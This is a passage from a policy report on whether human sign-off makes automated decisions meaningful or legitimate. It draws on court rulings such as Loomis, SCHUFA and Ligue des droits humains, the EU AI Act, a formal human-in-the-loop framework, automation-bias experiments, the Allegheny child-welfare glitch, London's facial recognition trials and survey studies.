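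Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases, because of circumstances the tool misses. The Wisconsin Supreme Court quoted this and said it expected judges to exercise discretion in the same way, but it didn't ask how often judges actually departed from the scores.

Under *Loomis*, therefore, a person's signature helps to justify a decision as long as that person also gives reasons. But another part of the opinion would make it harder for an agency to use the case to defend a secret list. Loomis had received the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, and could dispute any of them. The justices used this to distinguish his case from *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a trial judge had sentenced a man to death partly based on a confidential report. A plurality of the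 US Supreme Court concluded that this violated due process because the man had no chance to deny or explain the information. The teacher is in the same position as the man in Florida, although the stakes are far lower, and courts often require less procedure for administrative decisions than for criminal sentences.

### A credit score that counted as the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is a contrasting case. SCHUFA, a private German company, sells banks estimates of how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers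 made the decisions.

If that defence had worked, Article 22 would have been easy to avoid. SCHUFA would have owed OQ no explanation because it hadn't made a decision, and the bank couldn't have explained the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. To close this gap, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Scoring was therefore prohibited unless an exception in Article 22 applied.

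In this ruling, the court looked past formal human sign-off to how banks made decisions in practice. Nobody disputed that a bank could lend to someone with a poor score, but the court gave that freedom little weight because banks almost never used it.

The legal question in the SCHUFA case didn't depend on whether the scores were accurate, and the court didn't ask whether people with low scores really failed to repay. People need to be able to examine a calculation that affects them whether or not it is usually accurate. A log showing that reviewers approved nearly all of a machine's recommendations could therefore be much more useful to a claimant than to a researcher, since a high approval rate may only mean that the machine is usually right.

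A claimant still has to obtain the log. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges relied on the referring court's description of how banks used the scores. Lending is a large commercial practice that outsiders can study, but a person on a suspicion list would first have to persuade a national court to investigate how an agency's analysts behave.

The reasoning also fits some parts of the ministry's system better than others. The court worried about a gap between the organisation that knew how the score worked and the one that acted on it. The model and the analyst belong to the same ministry, so that concern doesn't apply to them. It does apply to the neighbouring state's border police, who act on the teacher's entry but can't explain it, while the ministry can say it only shared information. The ruling concerns the GDPR, so a lawyer would have to persuade a court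 to read the police directive the same way, though the two texts use very similar language.

### Five false matches in six

The European ruling on the system most like a suspicion list concerns air travel. An EU directive requires airlines to send governments the booking details of everyone who flies into or out of the Union. A police unit in each country uses software to check these details against police databases and criteria set in advance. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's law implementing the directive in 2017, and the Belgian Constitutional Court sent ten questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

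In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to address the software's high error rate. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that at least five out of every six people the software flagged were false matches. The true error rate may have been even higher, because any match that a reviewer wrongly confirmed was counted as a success.

The judges upheld the directive anyway. They reasoned that the system had identified some dangerous passengers, and that its suitability "essentially depends" on humans properly checking the matches. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, published by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argues that the error rate should have been enough to show the software was unsuitable. This goes slightly too far, because if reviewers clear the false matches before anyone acts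 on them, most of the people affected only have an official look at their booking. But EDRi is right that the court upheld an error-prone system because of manual review. The ruling is some of the best evidence for the claim that human review makes automated suspicion lawful, since the court explicitly gave the review as a reason.

In return, the judges demanded far more than a signature:

- Each country must give its reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and for spotting discrimination.
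- If the review produces no reasonable suspicion, the unit must not pass the match on.
- The unit must keep records of each review so that others can check whether it was lawful.
- Where the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must give preference to the reviewer.
- The reviewers, the unit's data protection officer and the national regulator must have enough staff and equipment to do their work.

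The judges also ruled out machine learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention. One reason was that it might be impossible to tell why such a system had produced a match. That could make individual review pointless and leave the passenger with no effective way to challenge the result in court. The ruling treats a reviewer's inability to understand a system as a reason to ban it, whereas many policies would add another reviewer.

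The reasoning behind the ban also applies to the ministry's language model, because the analyst can't tell why the model gave the teacher's message a score of 87 either. The ministry could object that its model doesn't rewrite itself, since engineers finalize its settings before anyone uses it. That would probably put the model outside the ban's literal wording.

Unlike the teacher, passengers are entitled to understand how the criteria and the software operate, in enough detail to decide whether to go to court. The authorities must make sure they can, but needn't reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. If the case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence. The passenger must be able to as well, except where there is a threat to state security. An agency that lists people as extremists is likely to invoke that exception often, and the judge may then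 be the only outsider who sees how the reviewer reached a conclusion.

The court also refused to let governments use the booking data for purposes outside the directive's list, which covers terrorism and serious crime. Belgium had added general monitoring by its intelligence services to that list. Human review was a condition of using the data for a listed purpose, and it could not make any other use lawful.

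*Ligue des droits humains* is more demanding than *Loomis* because it makes the system's lawfulness depend partly on the quality of human review, not just on its presence. But the judges were interpreting a directive and didn't inspect the work of any passenger information unit. Their requirements protect passengers only if regulators and national courts check that reviewers have followed them.

### The AI Act and the call for human control

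Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, which include many used by police and border authorities, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or override its output. A screen that hid the original message behind the model's summary would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

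Remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the fields in which a false match is most likely to lead to detention.

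A second reviewer helps only if his mistakes differ from the first one's. In the earlier example of 100 flagged messages, one analyst left 19 innocent people on the list. If a second analyst with the same error rate read the messages independently, about four of those people would remain, although the pair would also miss more of the real threats. If both analysts read the same misleading summary, the second might remove nobody.

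These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a security service could run the model that scored the teacher's message without meeting the Act's oversight requirements.

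On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham was warning about AI that might soon improve itself without human direction, which is a different problem from an analyst who approves everything. But none of the four headings defines control, and British law already contains two possible definitions. An agreement could require real changes to the ministry's system if control means meaningful involvement, but the ministry already complies if control means an opportunity to accept or reject.

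### Defining involvement mathematically

Most of these rules depend on adjectives such as "meaningful" and "effective". Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, try to replace them with a classification that somebody could check against a system's design. They treat the human as the outside source in an oracle machine, a concept from computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can and can't compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source and continue with the answer, without access to how the source arrived at it.

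Write *T* for the program and *f* for the human's answers. The combined system *T^f* then produces results that may depend on both. A question to the human is "real" if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. Stopping the program so that it produces no output doesn't count as a different output. Counting real questions gives three kinds of system, which Chiodo and colleagues illustrate with a program that plans a car journey:

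| | Real questions | Mathematical counterpart | Route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trivial monitoring** | None | Total function | The driver accepts or rejects one route |
| **Endpoint action** | One, at the end | Many-one reduction | The driver chooses between several routes |
| **Involved interaction** | More than one, perhaps without limit | Turing reduction | The driver and the program work out the journey together |

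In trivial monitoring, the input alone determines the output, and the human can only block that output. In an endpoint action, the program turns the whole problem into one question and returns the human's answer as its output. In an involved interaction, each answer can determine the program's next step or question.

On this account the analyst is a trivial monitor, because he can let the model's entry through or stop it but can't change its category or add what he knows about musicians. Chiodo and colleagues think that Article 22 generally prohibits such arrangements for significant decisions, and that regulators currently treat an endpoint action as enough. They read the SCHUFA case as a weak endpoint action that had reverted to trivial monitoring. They would prefer the law to require involved interaction.

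The classification is precise, but it does not measure the quality of the review. An analyst who spent an hour on each message and rejected most of the flags would still be a trivial monitor if he could only accept or reject them. The ministry could move him to a higher category by adding a menu that let him change "extremism" to "public disorder". He would then have a real question to answer, even if he still clicked after eleven seconds. The classification also depends on how the system records rejections. If a rejection produces a record that reads "cleared", that record could count as an output, which would make the same analyst an endpoint actor without any change to his work.

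Chiodo and colleagues anticipate part of this, warning that a program can include pointless questions or discard the answers, and that proving a system isn't effectively a simpler one requires a close analysis of the whole process. They therefore pair the classification with a list of ways human review fails, including biased output, bad screens, fatigue, lack of courage and outside pressure. They also note that two systems can be equivalent in theory but very different to use. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish the same possibilities as one list of 1,048,576 options, but nobody could use the list.

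A better screen could show the analyst the message before the system creates an entry, and ask him whether it mentions a weapon, whether it refers to a public event and whether the flagged phrase has an innocent meaning. A court could compare his recorded answers with the message, and he would find it harder to approve the flag without reading the message.

But asking the analyst more questions would make it harder to say who was responsible. If he accepts or rejects one finished entry, an investigator can easily see what he contributed. If he answers a dozen questions and the model combines the answers, there is a fuller record of the decision, but it may be impossible to tell which step caused a mistake. Chiodo and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable. They point to British asbestos cases as a possible model for sharing liability. In those cases, workers had developed a fatal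 cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could prove whose fibres had caused the disease, so the courts made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Under that approach, the analyst in the teacher's case could share liability with the supplier that proposed the threshold of 80 and the official who accepted it.

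## Experiments and operational figures on whether reviewers overrule the machine

A court deciding whether a reviewer's involvement is meaningful will probably ask how often he disagrees with the machine. That rate means little unless the court also knows how often the machine's flags are wrong, which depends heavily on how rare the danger is.

### Ten thousand false flags

A hypothetical interior ministry screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are real threats. Its software catches 90 per cent of the threats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 900 threats and 9,990 of the other 999,000 people, so only about 8 per cent of the 10,890 people it flags are threats.

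A flagged person has about a 1 in 12 chance of being a threat, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a person picked at random. That is a good reason to look more closely at someone, but not to stop her at an airport.

Even if the software wrongly flagged only one harmless person in 1,000, a tenth of the earlier rate, slightly more than half of its flags would still be false. For nine flags in ten to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 10,000.

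Reviewers therefore have to remove most of the names, and the cost depends on how long they take. At 20 seconds per flag, one analyst could review all 10,890 in 60.5 hours, or about a week and a half. At 30 minutes per flag, the work would take 5,445 hours, or about three years. An interior ministry can easily afford three analysts for a year, but it would need more than 150 if it repeated the screening every week and got a new set of flags each time.

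### What an approval rate leaves out

Now take a much better tool, 97 per cent of whose flags are correct. A perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent of them. So would a careless reviewer who rejects 3 per cent at random, perhaps because his supervisor likes to see a few rejections. For 1,000 flags, their results would look like this:

| | Perfect reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| **Flags approved** | 970 | 970 |
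| **False flags rejected** | 30 of 30 | About 1 of 30 |
| **Correct flags rejected** | 0 of 970 | About 29 of 970 |

Although his approval rate is perfect, the careless reviewer does the ministry more harm than good, because he spares one harmless person and lets 29 threats go.

If *a* is the approval rate and *p* is the estimated share of flags that are correct, reviewers wrongly approve at least *a* − *p* of all flags, even if they approve every correct one. For the tool that produced 10,890 flags, *p* is about 0.08. If analysts approved 95 per cent of those flags, they would put at least 9,400 harmless people on the list. For the tool whose flags are 97 per cent correct, a 95 per cent approval rate does not show that reviewers approved any wrong flags, because *a* − *p* is below zero.

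An auditor could quickly tell the two reviewers apart by planting false flags, because the perfect reviewer would reject all of them and the careless one about 3 per cent. If an analyst approves all of 50 planted false flags, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the analyst catches fewer than about 6 per cent of such errors. The auditor should also plant some flags known to be correct, because an analyst who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The useful measure is the difference between the analyst's rejection rates for false and correct flags, which is 100 percentage points for the perfect reviewer and zero for the careless one.

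Planted flags have to look real, and the ministry must delete any that the analyst approves before they reach the border police. Auditors can also plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Re-reviewing real flags avoids this limitation. The ministry takes a random sample of flags and gives the original messages to experienced people who haven't seen the score, the summary or the first analyst's decision. It should mix in some messages that the software didn't flag, so that the re-reviewers can't assume that every message is suspicious. At 30 minutes each, 200 messages take 100 hours, far less time than reviewing every flag at that speed.

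Re-reviewers make mistakes too, and a category like "risk of violence" often has no definite answer to check their verdicts against. If two re-reviewers disagree on half the messages, their verdicts can't show that the first analyst was careless.

Logs take even less work to check and can settle some cases immediately. If a message takes a day to obtain, an analyst who approves the flag eleven seconds after it arrives hasn't read it. Longer times prove less, because he may have left the file open while doing something else. His written reasons can help if they mention facts that the model's summary left out. Rejecting the schoolteacher's flag because the message is about her brother's band shows that he read the message, whereas if he approves it because she "refers to explosives", he may only have copied the summary.

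Policies that require human oversight rarely cite this sort of evidence. Green found that those that mention research on how people work with algorithms usually express reservations, particularly about people relying on the algorithm too much.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In the experiments closest to security work, participants decide whether an aircraft belongs to their own side or an enemy. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave this task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to recognise aircraft by wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they completed ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft in each.

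In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. If they are right, a short course on AI could make an analyst trust the machine more, but the experiment didn't assign anyone to learn about AI. The lower rate among the most knowledgeable is the least certain part of the pattern, because few participants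 scored near the top of the scale. Some of the advice was also correct, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake.

Skill at the task also mattered. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every one right. Participants also switched more often in harder rounds. An analyst who has never investigated extremism may therefore defer to the model because he doubts his own judgement, whatever he thinks of the model.

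In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The main results come from the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the members of the public did so in 9.0 per cent.

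Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. Where it was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Even untrained people with a few seconds to look usually didn't adopt the machine's mistake, which is much better than the rubber-stamping that critics describe.

The cadets' advantage could come from their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest. The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The difference in how often the two groups followed wrong advice remained after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. But the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of West Point's training.

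The study also reports the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. Both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues describe the analysis as covering only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, yet it contains 516 trials, about as many as had any AI advice at all. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and an AI advised them in about 44 per cent of rounds, which makes roughly 520 trials. The analysis therefore seems to include people who had already given the correct answer and had nothing to change.

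The same problem would make people look better at resisting bad advice than they were, because someone who had independently given the same wrong answer as the AI would count as having resisted it. The true rate at which people gave up a correct answer for a wrong one could be well above 8.3 or 18.2 per cent.

Cadets switched after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from a thoroughly tested adviser and 4.6 per cent from one still in testing. It made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets trust systems to the right degree. Testing is normally a good reason for trust, but in this experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. A ministry could probably raise its approval rate by telling analysts that the model had been extensively tested, without changing the model.

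Participants in the experiments also saw the aircraft themselves and answered before they saw the advice. The ministry's analyst has neither advantage and would probably defer more than they did, although neither experiment tested his situation. But real reviewers may have more time than the experiments' short limits allowed. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to review targets from Lavender, an Israeli army system, were likely incorrect.

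Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The analysts checking the tool that is right 97 per cent of the time might therefore be the least likely to notice its mistakes.

Military accidents show why teaching people to distrust machines wouldn't solve the problem. In 2003, errors in the Patriot missile batteries' automated system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the established practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output.

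### Hurry, experience and fluent summaries

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how AI advice affects judgements in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue and other samples. The advice influenced people's final judgements more when they were short of time. More experienced professionals relied on it less, which protected them from its errors but may also have led them to ignore good advice.

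People who felt more confident in their decisions also relied more on the AI. If a supervisor asks an analyst how sure he is about a flag, the answer may therefore mainly reflect the analyst's trust in the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also draws a mixed conclusion from research in several fields. People over-rely on new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, but how much they do so seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether they are accountable for the result. The ministry's analyst has to justify only his rejections, so accountability probably pushes him towards agreeing with the model.

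Language models might make over-reliance worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that they give advice on many subjects in the same voice, so users who can't check a subject can hardly judge the advice. A summary of the teacher's message would probably read as smoothly as a summary of a real bomber's. The aircraft experiments can't show how much this matters, because the AI there gave only an identification, without a persuasive explanation of why it was right.

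### The glitch in Allegheny County

The best evidence that officials can catch a machine's errors in real work comes from a software fault in Allegheny County's child welfare tool. Since August 2016, staff on the county's hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect have used the tool to score each family's risk from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home is 18 or higher, the tool marks the case for a "mandatory" investigation. Staff can still decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

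For a time, faulty database queries gave the tool zeros in place of information about the family, so some of the scores it displayed were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff did, using 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction. Nobody could ethically run this as an experiment, since it would mean deliberately giving staff false information about children who might be in danger.

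Staff paid attention to the tool. Before its introduction, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. But they didn't always follow it. They investigated 66 per cent of the cases it actually marked as mandatory, and only 57 per cent of those it had marked because of the glitch.

Staff did best when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest. Even when the displayed score for a child's risk of removal from home was more than 12 points too low, staff were as likely to investigate a case that should have been marked for mandatory investigation as one that the tool had correctly marked. The results of the investigations suggest that these were good decisions.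 Among investigated families in the same score range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high, the error that matters most for suspicion lists. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear effect only among the highest scores, and even there, staff investigated most of the families that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory. But many of those scores may have been only slightly too high, and a family with a true score of 17 could still need a visit. A score counts as wrong here if it differed from the one the model should have produced, so a child with a wrong score may still have been at risk.

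The ministry's analyst would find it harder to do as well. Allegheny's staff had listened to the call and could open the county's records, which contained much of the information that the tool had wrongly read as zeros. They had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this information and experience probably helped, and they wonder whether staff hired later would perform as well. An agency that starts with experienced investigators could therefore run a successful trial but get worse review ten years later, after they have retired.

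The glitch was also unusually easy to spot. When a family with three earlier investigations on record gets a low score, something is obviously wrong. But when a language model misclassifies a joke, no database contains the right answer, so analysts have to recognise the joke themselves.

Allegheny's tool displayed a number without explaining it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that showing the information behind the number might have exposed the glitch, but might also have led staff to think they didn't need to look at the original records. The ministry's two-sentence summary also risks discouraging reviewers from reading the original message, and it is unlikely to expose an error because it contains no extract from that message.

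### Whose flags reviewers reject

A reviewer can disagree with the machine often and still make a list less fair. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow a machine's advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In two experiments, participants evaluated teachers using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They gave an algorithm's prediction no more weight than a human expert's, so the researchers found no automation bias. But in the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

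De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research by Alex Albright that found something similar among real judges making bail decisions in Kentucky. The judges overruled low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the tool did not significantly change racial disparities, and there was no sign that staff were more willing to overrule it for families from richer neighbourhoods.

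For a suspicion list, selective adherence would mean that analysts rejected flags on people like themselves and approved flags on an unpopular minority. The overall approval rate could still look acceptable. Auditors could test for this by planting a false flag, such as one on the teacher's message, with a name from the majority for some analysts and a name from the minority for others. If analysts approved the flag more often with the minority name, human review would be adding discrimination that the software's score didn't contain.

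### Forty-two faces in London

Between 2016 and 2019, London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with pictures on a watchlist. Fussey and Murray observed the last six for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019). The software raised an alert when a passer-by's face and a watchlist picture had a similarity score of at least 0.55. Officers in a control room or van then compared the two images and decided whether the match was credible. If they thought it was, they radioed a description to colleagues on the street, who stopped the person and checked their identity.

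The researchers could analyse 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 and accepted 26. Four of the people they wanted to stop disappeared into the crowd. They stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person and 8 were the right one.

The officers rejected 38 per cent of matches, so they weren't simply rubber-stamping them. But nearly two-thirds of the accepted matches that they were able to check were wrong. Two of the rejected matches were easy to dismiss because the passer-by and the person on the watchlist were of different sexes. Nobody checked the identities of people whose matches officers had rejected, so it isn't possible to calculate how much better the officers were than chance.

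Officers' decisions also changed greatly over time, which the totals don't show. In the first two trials, officers accepted all five matches that they could act on, and all five were wrong. They first rejected a match midway through the third trial, after accepting seven in a row, of which only one was right. From that first rejection onwards, they rejected 16 of 35. An auditor who attended only the first two trials would have reported nominal review, even though officers rejected nearly half of the matches in the last three.

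Fussey and Murray describe officers becoming more confident in their own judgement as the trials went on. The size of the watchlists, the locations and the equipment also changed. The police briefings may have contributed to the early mistakes. They told officers that human judgement was essential, but one briefing also described the technology as "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". The West Point results suggest that such assurances could have made officers more willing to accept a match.

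The procedure also favoured stopping people, which Fussey and Murray call a "presumption to intervene". In the last trial, officers in the van adopted a policy of intervening whenever they disagreed about a match. Sometimes they radioed a description to officers on the street while still deliberating, so that the person wouldn't be lost from sight. The street officers tried to stop the person every time this happened, even when the control room then decided that the match wasn't credible.

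Handheld devices strengthened the presumption. The police meant the devices to provide a second check, but the devices alerted officers on the street at the same time as the control room and also displayed possible matches below the 0.55 threshold. In the last trial, street officers made the decisive choice to stop someone at least five times, and they were right twice. They often overruled the control room's decisions against a stop, but never its decisions to make one.

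A second reviewer can therefore make a system more or less cautious, depending on how the agency combines the two decisions. If two reviewers each independently approve one false flag in five, 4 per cent of false flags get through when both must approve, but 36 per cent do when either can approve alone. The EU's rule that two people must verify a biometric match requires both to approve, while London's handheld devices were closer to letting either approve alone.

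More deliberation wouldn't always have helped. During a trial in Soho, one officer left the van to stop a man while his colleagues were still comparing the pictures and were concluding that the man looked the wrong age. The match was correct, and it was the only one verified as correct that day.

Checking someone's identity also couldn't show whether that person belonged on the watchlist. At one of the Romford trials, the software and the officers both correctly recognised a person whose case the courts had already dealt with, and the police let the person go. The watchlist was out of date because officers had to assemble it by hand from several databases. Fussey and Murray rightly count this among the eight correct matches, although the stop was a mistake.

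The police found out about that mistake the same day. Officers who stopped the wrong person usually learned it within minutes from an identity document or a fingerprint scanner, which probably helped make them more sceptical. The ministry's analyst gets no such correction, so he could repeat the same mistake for years.

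## Survey experiments on whether human involvement makes decisions seem legitimate

Most of the facial recognition matches that police officers in London accepted and managed to check were wrong. A passer-by who heard that a person checks every match might still have found the system more acceptable. Researchers have to measure that reaction separately from the quality of the review, and they mostly use vignettes, short descriptions of invented situations.

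Researchers can use a survey experiment to test whether an analyst's sign-off makes a ministry's list of people seem more legitimate. They could tell half their respondents that software puts people on the list, tell the other half that an analyst approves each name first, and ask everyone how acceptable the list is. If they assign the versions at random and the groups are large, the mention of the analyst is the only likely reason for a difference in the average answers. Researchers can also vary several details at once to compare the effect of a reviewer with that of, say, a lower error rate.

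Survey experiments measure what people say about an imaginary case, which may differ from what they would do if an officer stopped them at an airport. They also provide no evidence about lists the public has never heard of. Respondents know only what is in the vignette, so if it describes a careful reviewer, the study measures the appeal of careful review, which the ministry's analyst doesn't provide.

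### "A professional to oversee the decision"

Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, provide the most detailed evidence that human involvement adds legitimacy. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. One group of 294 people rated decisions by a computer program, and another 305 people rated similar decisions by people. Each respondent read 30 vignettes and used a slider to rate their agreement with the statement "This decision is legitimate". The slider ran from −100 to +100, though respondents didn't see the numbers.

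The vignettes covered five decisions: which potholes a city repairs, how a state divides its education funds, which neighbourhoods the police patrol, which health services a patient receives and which prisoners get parole. They also varied the source of the data and the share of decisions that turned out to be wrong, from 10 to 50 per cent. For computer programs, a last sentence described how the organisation governed the system. The average ratings were:

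| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
| **Program, with no notice or oversight** | −26.39 |
| **Program, and the organisation notifies citizens** | −3.86 |
| **Program, and a professional oversees it** | 8.94 |
| **People** | −8.72 |

Oversight by a professional raised the rating by about 11 points compared with notice, after accounting for the other details. Each additional 10 percentage points of errors lowered it by about the same amount, so the oversight offset roughly one extra wrong decision in ten.

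The gap between oversight and no governance was much larger, at 34 points. If the effects add up, a program that was wrong 40 per cent of the time but had a professional overseeing it would seem about as legitimate as one that was wrong 10 per cent of the time and had no oversight. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the vignettes without governance stated that the organisation provided no notice or oversight, which few agencies would say publicly.

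Waldman and Martin found that oversight helped most with the most important decisions, the opposite of what they expected. Compared with notice, it added 19 points for parole, 17 for police patrols and 13 for health services. For potholes it added only 2, too little to distinguish from chance. If the same pattern holds for suspicion lists, a sign-off would add the most legitimacy to decisions in which mistakes are especially harmful.

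In the sample vignette, the organisation "hires a professional to oversee the decision"; elsewhere the paper gives the wording as "a privacy professional". Respondents didn't learn whether this person could overrule the program, how long each case took or how often the program's decision changed, so the interior ministry could truthfully describe its analyst in the same words.

The study therefore shows that a bare claim of oversight can make a system seem more legitimate, but not that the benefit would survive if people learned the oversight was empty. Respondents also read the error rate before they learned about the professional, so they could reasonably have assumed that the professional would catch some of those errors. Waldman and Martin suggest that a human may reassure people that somebody is checking. On that reading, respondents were predicting what the reviewer would do, rather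 than responding to what Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call skeuomorphic humanity, a human presence kept for decoration. In the ministry's case, that prediction would be wrong.

Decisions made entirely by people scored lower than those made by a program with a professional, so a general preference for human judgement can't explain the results. Respondents also penalized people more for mistakes, with each additional 10 percentage points of errors lowering the score of human decision-makers by about 15 points, compared with 11 for programs.

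### One version or thirty

Someone who rates 30 vignettes in ten minutes soon notices which sentences keep changing, but a newspaper reader sees only one description of a system and may not think about the word "oversee". *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Nagtegaal in which, for complex tasks, people preferred a human working with an algorithm when they saw the alternatives side by side, but not when separate groups each saw one. The 11 points may therefore overstate the effect of a single announcement.

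Yurrita and colleagues avoided this by giving each of their 223 participants only one version of a scenario based on a system that Amsterdam had proposed for finding illegal holiday rentals. In the automated version, software assessed a reported property and a warning letter followed. In the other, a civil servant evaluated the software's output and used their own judgement to decide whether to send the letter. Participants rated the version with a civil servant as considerably more able and more benevolent, although average benevolence ratings were below the midpoint for both versions. The higher ratings for ability and integrity seemed to explain why participants also found that version fairer.

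Two earlier studies that they cite found no significant difference between full automation and a human supervisor. The supervisor oversaw every decision in one study and only those where the software's confidence was low in the other. These studies differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that people respond to the human's role. If so, a ministry would do better to announce that "an analyst decides" than that "an analyst supervises the system". It could defend either statement because its analyst gives the final approval.

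Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo used an online experiment about nursing care to examine the effect of assuring people that humans remain involved in decisions. In her paper's title, she describes this assurance as important for public trust in AI. This is close to the claim critics make about sign-off, because an assurance is all that most people will ever get from an agency that keeps its list secret. Unlike the teacher, though, someone who receives a care plan can see whether it suits them and may meet the person responsible for it.

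*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the research, reports a study in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but still less fair than purely human ones. In Waldman and Martin's study, by contrast, algorithmic decisions with human oversight were rated above human ones. The review's wider findings are also mixed. Some studies found that human decisions seemed fairer, others that algorithmic ones did, and several found no difference.

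### Accuracy, cost and a right of appeal

In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between options that differ in several features at once, and researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, used this method to ask people in Britain to choose between systems that combined officials with AI to process applications for immigration visas and local parking permits. The systems differed in how much of the work people did, and in features such as accuracy, cost, transparency and the chance to appeal.

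More human involvement made the visa system more acceptable to respondents. It did the same for the parking permit system when officials had little discretion, but when officials had a lot of discretion, respondents preferred less human involvement. They may have worried that officials would favour their friends, though the experiment didn't establish the reason.

Greater accuracy, greater transparency, lower cost, a right of appeal, keeping data from being shared and keeping private companies out all increased both acceptance and perceived fairness. Human involvement affected perceived fairness less than it affected acceptance. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* reports an American experiment in which a clinician's presence made people 18.4 per cent more likely to choose a visit, but the AI's performance had a larger effect.

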